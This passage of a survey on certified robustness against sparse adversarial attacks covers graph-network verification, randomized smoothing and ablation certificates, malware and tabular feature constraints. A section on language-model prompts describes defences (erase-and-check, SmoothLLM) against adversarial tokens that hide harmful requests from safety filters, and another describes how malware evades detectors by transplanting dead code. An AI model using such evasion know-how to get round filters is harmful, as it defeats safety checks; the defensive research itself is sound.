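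Many graph networks also divide each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. If a new edge raises a node's degree from 4 to 5, all its existing messages shrink by about 11%. An attacker who changes one edge therefore also changes the weights of other edges nonlinearly.

*Verifying Message-Passing Neural Networks via Topology-Based Bounds Tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses mixed-integer programming to verify networks against attacks that add and remove edges. It uses the graph's structure and the attacker's budget to tighten the bounds on each node, which also tightens the constraints on products and ReLUs. Each branch can tighten the bounds further, since fixing one edge limits the changes the attacker can still make.

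*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features and Uncertain Graph Structure*, by Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, instead encloses the possible outputs with polynomial zonotopes, which can include products of noise terms. If an uncertain edge is 0.5 + 0.5e1 and a node's value is 1 + e2, their product is 0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5e1e2. The last term preserves the dependence between edge and node that an ordinary zonotope would have to approximate. But e1 can take any value between −1 and 1, so the enclosure includes outputs for half an edge, and the method can fail to verify a robust network.

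### What the hardness results mean

Finding an adversarial bit string is NP-complete if the budget t can grow with the number of bits. A ReLU network can compute any logical formula on bits, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark. If t equals the number of bits, the l0 ball contains every string, so an attack that makes the formula true exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A successful attack is easy to check, but no known method gives a short proof of robustness for every robust network. Counting the adversarial strings is at least as hard as finding one, because it would also count the formula's solutions.

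The same argument applies to tree ensembles. Small trees can each test one clause of a formula, and their total score reaches its maximum only if every clause is true.

These results don't apply when the budget is a fixed small number. With k bits and t = 3, the number of strings to test is polynomial, roughly k³/6. Even a polynomial number can be too large in practice, since at t = 5 and k = 1,000 there are roughly k⁵/120, or about 8 trillion, strings. For pixels that vary continuously, fixing t leaves a verification problem with only t free inputs (or 3t in colour). The number of linear pieces is then polynomial in the size of the network if its depth is fixed, but it can grow exponentially with depth.

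NP-completeness also concerns the worst network of a given size. If P and NP differ, no algorithm can be sound, complete and fast on every network. A verifier can still be fast on the networks people train, especially if they train them to be easy to verify. A method can also be fast and sound if it sometimes returns "unknown", as linear bound propagation does.

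## Fifth approach: certify a randomized version of the classifier

The verifiers described so far have to work through a network's layers, so larger networks are harder for them. Randomized smoothing avoids this by replacing the network, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier that runs it on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker's change can affect only a limited share of the copies, it can alter only that share of the votes, and a large enough majority will survive. This is true for any base classifier, regardless of its size or architecture.

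The method became popular for l2 changes, where each copy has Gaussian noise added to every pixel. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for that case. Few-pixel attacks need a different kind of randomness, because they can change a single pixel by far more than the noise does.

The guarantee applies only to the vote. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes smoothing as turning the model into a new classifier, which is then certified. If a company certifies the vote but deploys the base classifier alone to save time, changing one pixel may still change its prediction.

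### Hiding most of the pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the image from the base classifier. In each copy of a d-pixel image, they keep k randomly chosen pixels and mark the others as missing.

Suppose an attacker changes t pixels. If a copy keeps none of these, it looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so the base classifier casts the same vote. There are (d choose k) ways to choose the visible pixels, and (d − t choose k) of them avoid every changed pixel. The share of unaffected copies is therefore

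(d − t choose k) / (d choose k).

The remaining share, Δ, is the most that any label's share of the vote can rise or fall. If the top label has a share v of the votes, it keeps its majority whenever

v − Δ > 0.5.

For an MNIST image with d = 784, k = 45 and t = 8, the share of unaffected copies is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62.

Δ is then about 0.38, so the top label needs more than 88% of the votes. Δ is the same whichever eight pixels the attacker picks, so this one calculation covers all 3.4 billion billion choices.

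A second rule also uses the runner-up's share. The attack can lower the top label's share by at most Δ and raise the runner-up's by at most Δ, so the prediction is certified if the gap between them exceeds 2Δ. In the example, a label with 85% of the votes fails the first rule, but it passes the second if the runner-up has only 5%, because the gap of 80 points exceeds the required 76.

This argument uses no convex region, so fractional inputs can't cause false alarms. It loses precision because it assumes that every copy with a visible changed pixel votes for the attacker. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that, apart from possible ties, no ablation certificate that uses only the vote shares can do better for the top label, because some base classifier with those shares would behave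 that badly. A better bound has to use other information about the network, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

### How much to hide

Keeping fewer pixels makes it less likely that a changed pixel is among them, but also makes the image harder to recognize. The table shows this trade-off for Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier. Misclassified images are included in the median as failures, so at least half of all test images are both classified correctly and certified at the median budget. The last column is calculated from the formula and shows the largest t that could be certified even with a unanimous vote.

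| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified t | Largest possible t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

At k = 20, the votes are too divided for the high limit to help. At k = 100, they are nearly unanimous, but more than half of the copies would include at least one pixel changed by a six-pixel attack.

Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on such images, since it has to recognize them. To distinguish missing pixels from black ones, they encoded each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so that black is (0, 1), and encoded a missing pixel as (0, 0). Filling in missing pixels with the average grey instead lowered the median only from 8 to 7, perhaps because few real pixels have exactly that shade.

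The method scales to much larger networks than the deterministic verifiers can handle, since those struggle with three changed pixels on a small CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used a standard 50-layer network and kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels. The median certified budget on a sample of 400 images was 16 pixels. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 76% for the same kind of network without smoothing. Jia, Wang and colleagues certified that the correct label stays among the top three for 69.2% of ImageNet images when five pixels change. Converting an existing l2 guarantee into an l0 one gave only 9.0%.

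Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The true median robust budget therefore lies between 8 and 30 pixels, but the upper figure comes from one black-box attack on 275 images, and a stronger attack might lower it.

### Estimating the vote

An MNIST image has more than 10⁷³ possible sets of 45 visible pixels, so nobody can count all the votes. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random copies to identify the top label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. They then replaced the estimate with a lower confidence bound. If 89% of 10,000 copies vote for the top label, the true share is above 88.4% with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify t = 8. With the same 89% from 1,000 copies, the bound is only about 87.3%, which is too low.

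The guarantee is therefore statistical. At 95% confidence, the procedure may wrongly certify an image up to 5% of the time, though this is likely only when the true share is close to the threshold. Raising the confidence level reduces this risk, and using more copies limits the effect on the certified budgets. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the median certified budgets on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same. The prediction is also an estimate, and the classifier abstains when the leading labels are too close.

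Smoothing also shifts computation from verification to prediction. A smoothed classifier needs thousands of runs of the network for every prediction, whereas a network checked by a deterministic verifier needs only one, although the verification itself may take hours per image.

### Flipping bits at random

A smoothed classifier can also replace some features with random values instead of hiding them. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) keep each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise give it one of its other possible values, all equally likely. For binary features, this means flipping each bit with some probability p.

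Now every copy could have come from either the original or the attacked input, but the two probabilities can differ. Suppose p = 0.2 and the attacker flips two bits. Only those two bits matter, because the other bits have the same distribution in both cases. The copies fall into three groups, with zero, one, or two of those bits differing from the original.

| Bits that differ from the original | Probability, starting from the original | Probability, starting from the attacked input | Likelihood ratio |
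|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

The verifier assumes the worst-case base classifier, whose correct votes fall on the copies that become rare after the attack. It therefore assigns the correct votes to the groups in order of their likelihood ratio. If the correct label has 90% of the votes, 64 percentage points go to the first group and 26 to the second. After the attack these become 4 and 26 points, so the label has only 30% of the votes and the certificate fails. If the label starts with 98%, the first two groups are full and the remaining 2 points go to the third, where they become 32 after the attack. The label then has 4 + 32 + 32 = 68% of the votes, and the certificate holds. For two flips, the label must start with more than 96.9% of the votes for the certificate to hold.

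Lee and colleagues grouped the copies using all d features, which can produce (d + 1)² groups. For ImageNet, computing the certificate took four days. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) grouped them using only the features that the attacker changes, as in the table above. For binary data this leaves t + 1 groups, whatever the input size. They obtained the same certified accuracies on ImageNet in 2.5 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the network on the copies.

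For images, hiding pixels works better than randomizing them. Levine and Feizi, who hide pixels, report median certified budgets of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues, who randomize them, report 4 and 1, though their ImageNet figure counts single colour values rather than whole pixels. Hiding helps because the base classifier can distinguish hidden pixels from original ones, which it can't do reliably with randomized pixels. For ImageNet-sized inputs with uniformly random colours, Levine and Feizi calculate that a partly hidden copy carries more than twice as much information about the original as a randomized one, at settings that certify the same budget.

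### When almost every bit is zero

Flipping zeros and ones at the same rate works badly for sparse data, where zeros far outnumber ones. In Cora-ML, the citation graph from earlier sections, a node has about six edges on average. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping 1% of all possible edges would add about 28 random edges per node, far more than the real ones. A much lower rate would preserve the graph, but the method could then certify almost nothing.

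They therefore flip ones and zeros at different rates. Suppose the noise deletes 60% of the ones and turns 1% of the zeros into ones. The noise already deletes most of a document's words, so an attacker who deletes one word changes little. Filling the groups as before shows that the top label needs 69.7% of the votes to withstand one deletion and 82.5% to withstand one addition. If all bits flipped at a rate of 10%, it would need 94.4% in both cases.

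The next table gives the largest certified budget, averaged over the nodes of Cora-ML, for changes to the nodes' features.

| Randomization | Deletions only | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every bit with probability 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ablation, keeping 20% of features | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Flip 60% of ones, 1% of zeros | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| Flip 80% of ones, 1% of zeros | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| Flip 80% of ones, no zeros | 18.7 | 2.1 |

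The last row shows why some random additions are useful. If the noise never adds words, any copy containing a word the attacker added must have come from the attacked input, and it has to be counted as a vote against the original class. The noise deletes each added word from 80% of the copies. It deletes all the added words from 51% of the copies if there are three, but from only 41% if there are four. That is less than half, so no vote could certify four additions.

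Smoothing also avoids the products of variables that make edge changes hard for solvers. It works with any graph network and can certify changes to edges and features together, with separate flip rates for each. In the joint experiment, the rate for adding edges was 0.002%, which adds about 90 random edges to a graph that has 8,416. Additions were still especially hard to certify, since a few edges to nodes of another class can outweigh a typical node's own neighbours. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph networks they tested is really robust, particularly to changes in structure.

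### Deleting bytes from a program

Inserting one byte near the start of a file shifts every later byte, so a small edit can change many positions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead certifies robustness under edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another.

Each of their copies deletes every byte independently with probability p and closes the gaps. Although the noise only deletes, it protects against all three kinds of edit. If an attacker changes ABCD to ABXCD, every copy that has lost the X could also have come from ABCD. For a substitution, the same is true of copies that have lost the substituted byte. If the attacker makes t edits, the noise removes all traces of them with probability at least pᵗ, which leads to a condition much like the one for ablation:

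v − (1 − pᵗ) ≥ 0.5.

The bound is not tight. The usual method of grouping copies by likelihood ratio is intractable here because the same shortened sequence can arise from many different deletions.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues applied this to MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. The table shows their results on one of two malware datasets, where the unprotected network was 98.9% accurate. The last column again follows from the formula.

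| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified edits | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The medians are almost at the limit, so the vote must be nearly unanimous for most files. The deletion rate, rather than disagreement among the votes, determines the size of the guarantee. Surprisingly, the network can recognize malware from one byte in 200, but this may depend on the data. On the second dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

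A malware detector mainly has to resist attacks that make malicious files look benign, so the two labels can require different shares of the vote. Huang, Marchant and colleagues lowered the share needed to call a file malicious, which raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 edits without reducing accuracy. According to the formula, a detector with that guarantee would flag a file even if only about 5% of its copies looked malicious. The guarantee for benign files becomes much weaker, but few attackers have a reason to disguise benign files as malware.

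The median certified distance of 137 edits is only about 0.06% of a file, and many attacks change more than that. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four made far more edits than the certified distance. Four of the six attacks still succeeded least often against the smoothed detector.

### Separate models for separate features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, replace the random copies with a fixed set of models. They divide the features into non-overlapping groups and train one model on each group. Each pixel then affects only one model, so changing t pixels changes at most t votes.

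Suppose 60 models vote on an image, with 40 votes for "7", 15 for "1" and 5 for other digits. An attacker who controls one model can switch its vote from "7" to "1", which narrows the gap by two. After 12 switches the count is 28 to 27, so no attack on 12 pixels can change the label. In general, the certified budget is half the gap in votes between the top two labels, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties.

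The five votes for other digits are wasted under this rule, but a run-off uses them. After the first vote selects two labels, every model votes again by comparing its scores for only those two. The certificate must then rule out both attacks that reverse the second vote and attacks that keep the winner from reaching it.

The table shows median certified budgets in pixels and the average time to certify a prediction.

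| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Time per image, MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 7 | not given |
| Ablation, Jia, Wang and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 0.68 s and 5.4 s |
| Separate models, simple vote | 9 | 11 | 0.003 s and 0.007 s, for the better-scoring kind of vote |
| Separate models, run-off | 12 | 13 | 0.003 s and 0.007 s, for the better-scoring kind of vote |

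The guarantee is deterministic because it needs no sampling. It also holds if an attacker tampers with the same features in the training data, since each affected model still has only one vote. Certification is hundreds of times faster because it uses 60 to 115 small models instead of 100,000 runs of one network. On a single machine, training took about ten times as long as it did for ablation, but the models can be trained in parallel.

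Accuracy is the main weakness. At these medians, the run-off classifier correctly classified 87.2% of MNIST images and 62.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Using fewer models, each with more pixels, raised accuracy to 96.1% and 75.0% at a median of 10, compared with ablation's 93.1% and 64.7%. No model can use interactions between its own features and those of another group, so the method suits data in which many small groups of features are informative on their own. Spreading each group's pixels evenly over the image worked much better than choosing them at random.

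Voting isn't always the strongest method. On MNIST, its median certified radius of 12 pixels guarantees only that it certifies at least half the images at that radius, while Chiang and colleagues' interval-trained network certified well over 80% at ten pixels. Voting is clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, where it certifies 41.6% of images at 24 pixels and the interval-trained network certifies about a quarter at ten.

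### Prompts for language models

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), so changing t tokens is similar to changing t pixels. Ablation carries over directly if the task is to classify the prompt, for instance as harmful or harmless. If the prompt has 100 tokens and each copy shows 10, an attack on three tokens is invisible in about 73% of copies, so the top label needs just over 77% of the votes to be certified against that attack. But ten scattered tokens rarely reveal what someone is asking. Ablation works better on images because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information.

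A chatbot answers in free text, so the copies can't vote directly. Another program has to judge each answer, and the certificate then applies to that program's verdicts. The verdicts can be scores as well as labels, since *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing can certify the average of any bounded function, such as a harmfulness score between 0 and 1.

Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, protects a safety filter against added tokens without randomness. It runs the filter on the prompt and on every version with up to t tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker hides a harmful request by adding at most t tokens, one of the erased versions is the original request. The method therefore always catches the attack if the filter flags the original.

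The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token prompt, 21 checks cover any suffix of up to 20 tokens, and 1,811 cover a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt. If the added tokens can be scattered, even t = 3 takes 166,751 checks. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts, though in practice the errors on such similar texts would overlap. The guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests, because erasing tokens can't restore the original words.

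SmoothLLM, also from 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the model's answers, and follows the majority on whether the attack has succeeded. Its guarantee assumes that the adversarial text stops working once some number of its characters change. If five changes are enough and each of 100 characters changes with probability 10%, the attack fails on about 98% of copies. A later refinement makes the more realistic assumption that the attack survives such changes with a small probability, but that probability still has to be estimated from known attacks.

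This guarantee is much weaker than the ablation certificate, which holds for every attack within the budget. The strings of odd characters that automated searches produce are often fragile enough to satisfy the assumption, but a persuasive request in ordinary English may not be, because it stays intelligible despite a few typing errors.

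## Does the verified set match what an attacker can do?

A verifier's proof is about feature vectors, but a malware author changes a program and a fraudster changes an application form. A fixed procedure, called the feature mapping, then turns the changed object into the numbers that the classifier receives. Write φ for this mapping and z for the original object. The feature vectors that an attacker can really produce are

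R(z) = { φ(z′) : z′ is an object the attacker can make from z }.

A proof over a set V covers every real attack only if V contains all of R(z). If V also contains inputs outside R(z), a proof is still valid, but verification may fail for a classifier that no real attack can fool. If V misses part of R(z), a real attack may fool a classifier that was verified over V.

The l0 ball is a reasonable verified set V for few-pixel attacks. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) give images as a domain where an attacker can change any pixel independently of the others. For malware and tabular data, the same ball can both include changes an attacker can't make and exclude changes they can. Developers of few-pixel verifiers mostly accept the number of changed features as the way to define the set, while many malware researchers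 think the set must be based on what an attacker can do to the real object.

### Choosing changes by type of feature

Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified malware detectors and argued that a permitted change to the input should correspond to a meaningful change in the file. One of their features records whether a program has a debug section. An l∞ limit of 0.1% lets this flag move from 0 to 0.001, but in a real file it can only be 0 or 1.

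Robinette and colleagues' main dataset, BODMAS, describes 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs by 2,381 features each. Only five features are binary, while 2,091 hold hashed categories, 34 are discrete numbers with a large range, such as counts, and five are continuous, such as the file's entropy. They trained three small networks, each about 99% accurate. For 100 test files, they checked whether the label stayed the same when every feature of a chosen type could move by a given percentage of its range. The table shows how many of the 100 files the verifier nnenum proved robust.

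| Features that may move | Size of change | No hidden layer | 16 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 94 | 100 |
| All | 0.1% | 19 | 34 |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.1% | 96 | 100 |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68 | 92 |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56 | 82 |

A network without a hidden layer is linear, so the verifier's answer is exact and loose bounds can't explain the difference between 19 and 96. Nearly all of the other 81 files have a feature vector in the box that changes the label, but Robinette and colleagues did not check whether any of those vectors belongs to a program.

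The 96 proofs hold all other features fixed, so they don't cover a change such as importing one more library. That raises a count, but it also changes the file's size and hash, which belong to other feature types. Percentages of a feature's range are also poorly suited to whole-number counts. If a count ranges from 3 to 567, 0.1% of its range is 0.56, so the interval contains no other whole number. If a count ranges up to 4.3 billion, the same percentage allows a change of 4.3 million.

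The experiment provides little evidence about binary features in particular, because it changes them only in the tests where it changes all features, and never by enough to flip them.

Robinette and colleagues also verified networks that identify malware families from images, in which each pixel starts out as a byte of the program. They let all 4,096 pixels of the resized images change by up to 3/255. This has the same problem as the flag, since adding 1 to a byte may turn one machine instruction into another. They report that some families were much harder to verify than others. At 2/255, their verifier NNV could not prove any of five images from the family Autorun.K robust for any of the three networks. It proved all five from Skintrim.N robust, though that family had fewer training images. They suggest grading detectors by the difficulty of the samples they withstand, and conclude that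 finding meaningful features and changes needs more work.

### Vectors that belong to no object

Tables often store a category as a one-hot group, a set of flags of which exactly one is 1. With three payment types, the valid patterns are 100, 010 and 001. Switching between types takes two flips, so a single flip never gives a valid pattern. A form with ten such fields and five options per field has 50 flags. With t = 1, the l0 ball around a valid form contains no other valid form. With t = 2, it contains 1,275 altered strings, of which only 40 are valid forms.

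Totals cause a similar problem. If a network record lists bytes sent, bytes received and their sum, nobody can change just one of the three.

A verifier can add such rules to its input region when they are simple. One linear equation can require the flags in a group to add up to 1, and another can require the total to equal the sum of its parts. A verifier that uses the top-t bound can instead treat each categorical field as a single feature with several permitted values, like a word in a text, so that t counts fields rather than flags.

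Pierazzi and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint that are harder to express. The attacker needs a tool that can make the change, the modified program has to work as before, it should look plausible to an analyst, and the change has to survive cleaning steps such as dead-code removal. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, so no formula over the features can capture all of these constraints.

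A verified set may also contain changed inputs whose new label is correct. For example, if an attacker deletes the harmful part of a program, a detector should call the result harmless. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, looked for such cases among image counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN. They used a group of other networks as a stand-in for a human expert and accepted any label that about 30% of them chose. By this test, 6.9% of the counterexamples for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 were not real errors. When they checked by hand, for one network per dataset, the rates were about 13% and 6%. The counterexamples came from small changes to all pixels, so these rates don't apply to flipped bits.

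### One action can change many features

The errors so far make V too large. A small budget can make it too small, as Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on the Android malware detector DREBIN shows. DREBIN is a linear classifier over binary features that record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses, strings and other components. The attack cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserts them into malware behind a condition that is always false, so the code never runs but DREBIN still extracts its features. The attack also disguises the condition so that tools for removing dead code leave the inserted code in place.

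Inserted code has to be complete. An attacker who adds one function call must also include its parameters and the classes it depends on, and these introduce features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions side-effect features. They may make the app look more harmless or more suspicious, and the attacker generally can't calculate their effect in advance.

The attack also targeted Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. No weight exceeded 0.25 in this test. If an app's malicious score is 5, each flip can lower it by at most 0.25, so the app stays classified as malware under any 20 flips. That is a valid certificate for t = 20, but transplanting one piece of code could change more than 20 features.

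Although evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 feature changes on average, the attack evaded both detectors with every app on which the code-editing tool didn't crash, usually in less than 100 seconds per app. Apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the ordinary version. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by feature changes overestimates robustness. The hardening also reduced detection of unaltered test malware, from 90% with the ordinary version to 69% with Sec-SVM.

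### Insertions shift everything after them

Some classifiers read a file as a sequence, with one feature per position. If a classifier reads eight positions and an attacker inserts X at the front of ABCDEFGH, the classifier receives XABCDEFG. This single insertion changes all eight positions. In a long program, a substitution limit high enough to cover an insertion near the start would also cover nearly every other file of the same length, including harmless ones, so no useful detector could pass verification.

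RS-Del's certificates use edit distance, which counts an insertion as one change. Because t substitutions are at most t edits, a certificate for t edits also covers t substitutions, which makes it stronger than a certificate for t substitutions alone.

The problem comes from how the program is represented. Shifting the code doesn't change DREBIN's features, because they record whether something is present, not where it is. Edit distance still doesn't reflect how easy bulk changes are, since appending 10,000 bytes to a program takes one command but counts as 10,000 edits.

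### Better sets for malware and tables

A feature-space certificate is still valid if the verified set includes inputs an attacker can't produce. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that a real attack can exist only if there is also a successful attack on the features, within the feature constraints that follow from the real ones. A verifier that rules out all such feature attacks therefore rules out all real attacks. This answers the objection about one-hot groups and totals, although the impossible vectors may cause some proofs to fail. It doesn't help with transplanted code or insertions, where a small ball leaves out real attacks.

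A budget can reflect the attacker's effort more closely if it limits the total effort of the changes rather than the number of changed features. Finding the exact worst case is then a knapsack problem, as with graph edits that take unequal effort, but a sound bound is quick to compute. The verifier takes the changes in order of reduction per unit of effort, largest first, and counts a fraction of the last one if it doesn't fit whole. Suppose three changes lower a linear function by 6, 5 and 3 and take 3, 2 and 2 units of effort, and the budget is 4. The worst case within the budget is the second and third changes together, which lower the function by 8. The bound takes the second change and two thirds of the first, which gives 9.

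Someone has to supply the costs, and market prices are one source. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for $1,598 on average, and those listed with longer names for $298. Prices also rose with the number of followers. Chen and colleagues used these prices to decide which features an attacker can change cheaply, but didn't add them up in a budget. Costs also don't account for side effects, because one purchase or one piece of inserted code may change many features together. The verifier would have to apply the cost to the action and allow all the changes it can cause, as the boxes for PDF subtrees do.

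Tables usually mix categorical and numeric columns, and counting changed entries is a poor way to measure changes to the numeric ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) limits the number of changed categorical fields to d and sets an l2 limit on changes to the numeric columns. Its method randomly changes the categories and adds Gaussian noise to the numbers, then computes the worst case for both together.

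Separate certificates for the discrete and numeric columns would not cover an attacker who changes both. Suppose the correct label has 95% of the votes. The noise on a field with five possible values keeps the value 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, and the Gaussian noise on the numeric columns has a standard deviation of 1. The classifier tolerates any change to that field alone, or a move of up to 1.64 in the numeric columns alone. If the attacker changes both, the paper's formula gives a limit of only about 0.89 for the numeric move. The joint certificate still treats every combination within the two limits as possible, even if no such record could exist.

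Work on attacks has gone further in using the rules of real tables. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) includes relations between features, which earlier tabular attacks mostly ignored, and *TabularBench* (2024) uses this attack to compare deep tabular models. Results also depend on how an evaluation handles impossible records. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which infers integrity rules automatically and marks altered records that break them. The paper reports accuracy only on records that comply. Kernel machines were more robust than a neural network on phishing and bank marketing data, but less robust on census data.

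These figures are hard to compare with certified accuracy. For example, if 60 of 100 attacked records break a rule and 30 of the other 40 fool the model, accuracy on the 40 compliant records is 25%. But if the 60 count as failed attacks, the model withstands 70% of the attacks.

Realistic tests can also be very small. To keep the computation feasible, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reduces a network-intrusion dataset to four features: two numbers, the protocol and the connection state. A budget of t = 2 therefore lets an attacker change half the input.

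### Properties that hold for every input

Some guarantees need no limit on the number of changed features. If the monotonic trees in the PDF study detect a file, no amount of added content will hide it. Monotonicity also covers transplanted code and its side effects if the malicious score never falls when any of the added features rises. It holds for every possible input, whereas an l0 certificate holds only around one file and has to be computed again for the next.

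Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the PDF classifier, trained detectors to satisfy monotonicity and four other global properties. Their detectors are sums of rules. One rule for detecting websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency might subtract 1.99 from the score if the site doesn't use WebAssembly and runs at most one background worker. Training alternates between two steps:

1. An integer program with two copies of the input searches for a pair that violates a property, such as a site whose score falls when it runs more workers.
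2. Training adds a constraint that rules out this violation and adjusts the rules to recover accuracy.

Training ends when solving the integer program proves that no violating pair exists. For a detector of Twitter spam accounts, enforcing all five properties reduced the detection rate by 5.4% and raised the false alarm rate by 0.1%, compared with ordinary boosted trees. For the detector of mining websites, the false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training also took much longer, with a median of 29 hours for the spam-account detectors compared with about a minute for ordinary trees.

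One property, stability, uses the l0 count directly. It requires that changing one feature never moves the score by more than a constant c, so a file with score s withstands any s/c changes to the stable features. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on c, which Chen and colleagues set to 8 for the spam accounts. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, one change could then hide any account that the detector considers less than 99.97% likely to be spam.

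For the mining websites, c is 0.1 and there are seven features, so no two inputs can differ in score by more than 0.7. Scores above zero mean "malicious" and scores below zero mean "harmless", so a stable detector that gives both verdicts cannot score any site at 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a confidence of about 67%. Such a detector trivially satisfies another of the five properties, which protects sites flagged with at least 98% confidence, because there are no such sites.

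Monotonicity has limits too. The PDF trees were weak against attackers who deleted or moved content. The method also depends on choosing features that are hard to reduce. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotone detector for Windows malware that had many false alarms and whose detection rate was 13% lower on average.

### Testing certificates on real objects

The dispute is partly about an empirical question, whether classifiers with certificates in feature space resist attacks on real objects better than other classifiers. A direct test would compare a certified and an uncertified detector with the same detection and false alarm rates, and attack both by altering working files. For each altered file that evades detection, the testers would also measure how far its feature vector is from the original's and compare that distance with the certified budget. If the original file had a sound certificate,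 the distance must exceed the budget, and the size of the excess would show whether a slightly larger budget could have stopped the attack.

Existing results are mixed. Verified training made the PDF classifier harder to evade with real files, though attacks outside its verified properties eventually succeeded. Sec-SVM is close to a certified model, because the top-t bound gives the exact number of flips a linear classifier withstands. Its larger flip budgets, however, did not stop any of the completed attacks.

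Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, used seven datasets to test a related question, whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects models against realistic attacks. Unrealistic examples take little compute to generate but need not correspond to real objects. Training on them protected botnet detectors well, gave text classifiers limited protection, and did not protect malware detectors. Generating more of them didn't help the text classifiers or the malware detectors.

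They explain the differences by the direction and size of the changes, where size is the distance an attack moves an input divided by the distance to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wants. For malware, the unrealistic attacks moved inputs in different directions from the realistic ones, and by a much shorter distance. These models had no certificates. With a certificate, a difference in direction should matter less, because the certificate covers every direction within its budget, but a difference in size would matter just as much, because the certificate doesn't cover a realistic attack that goes beyond the budget.

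Such tests may be rare partly because realistic attacks are slow to generate. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, a realistic malware example took 45 seconds to generate and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 realistic examples would take more than five days, compared with 20 seconds for the unrealistic ones.
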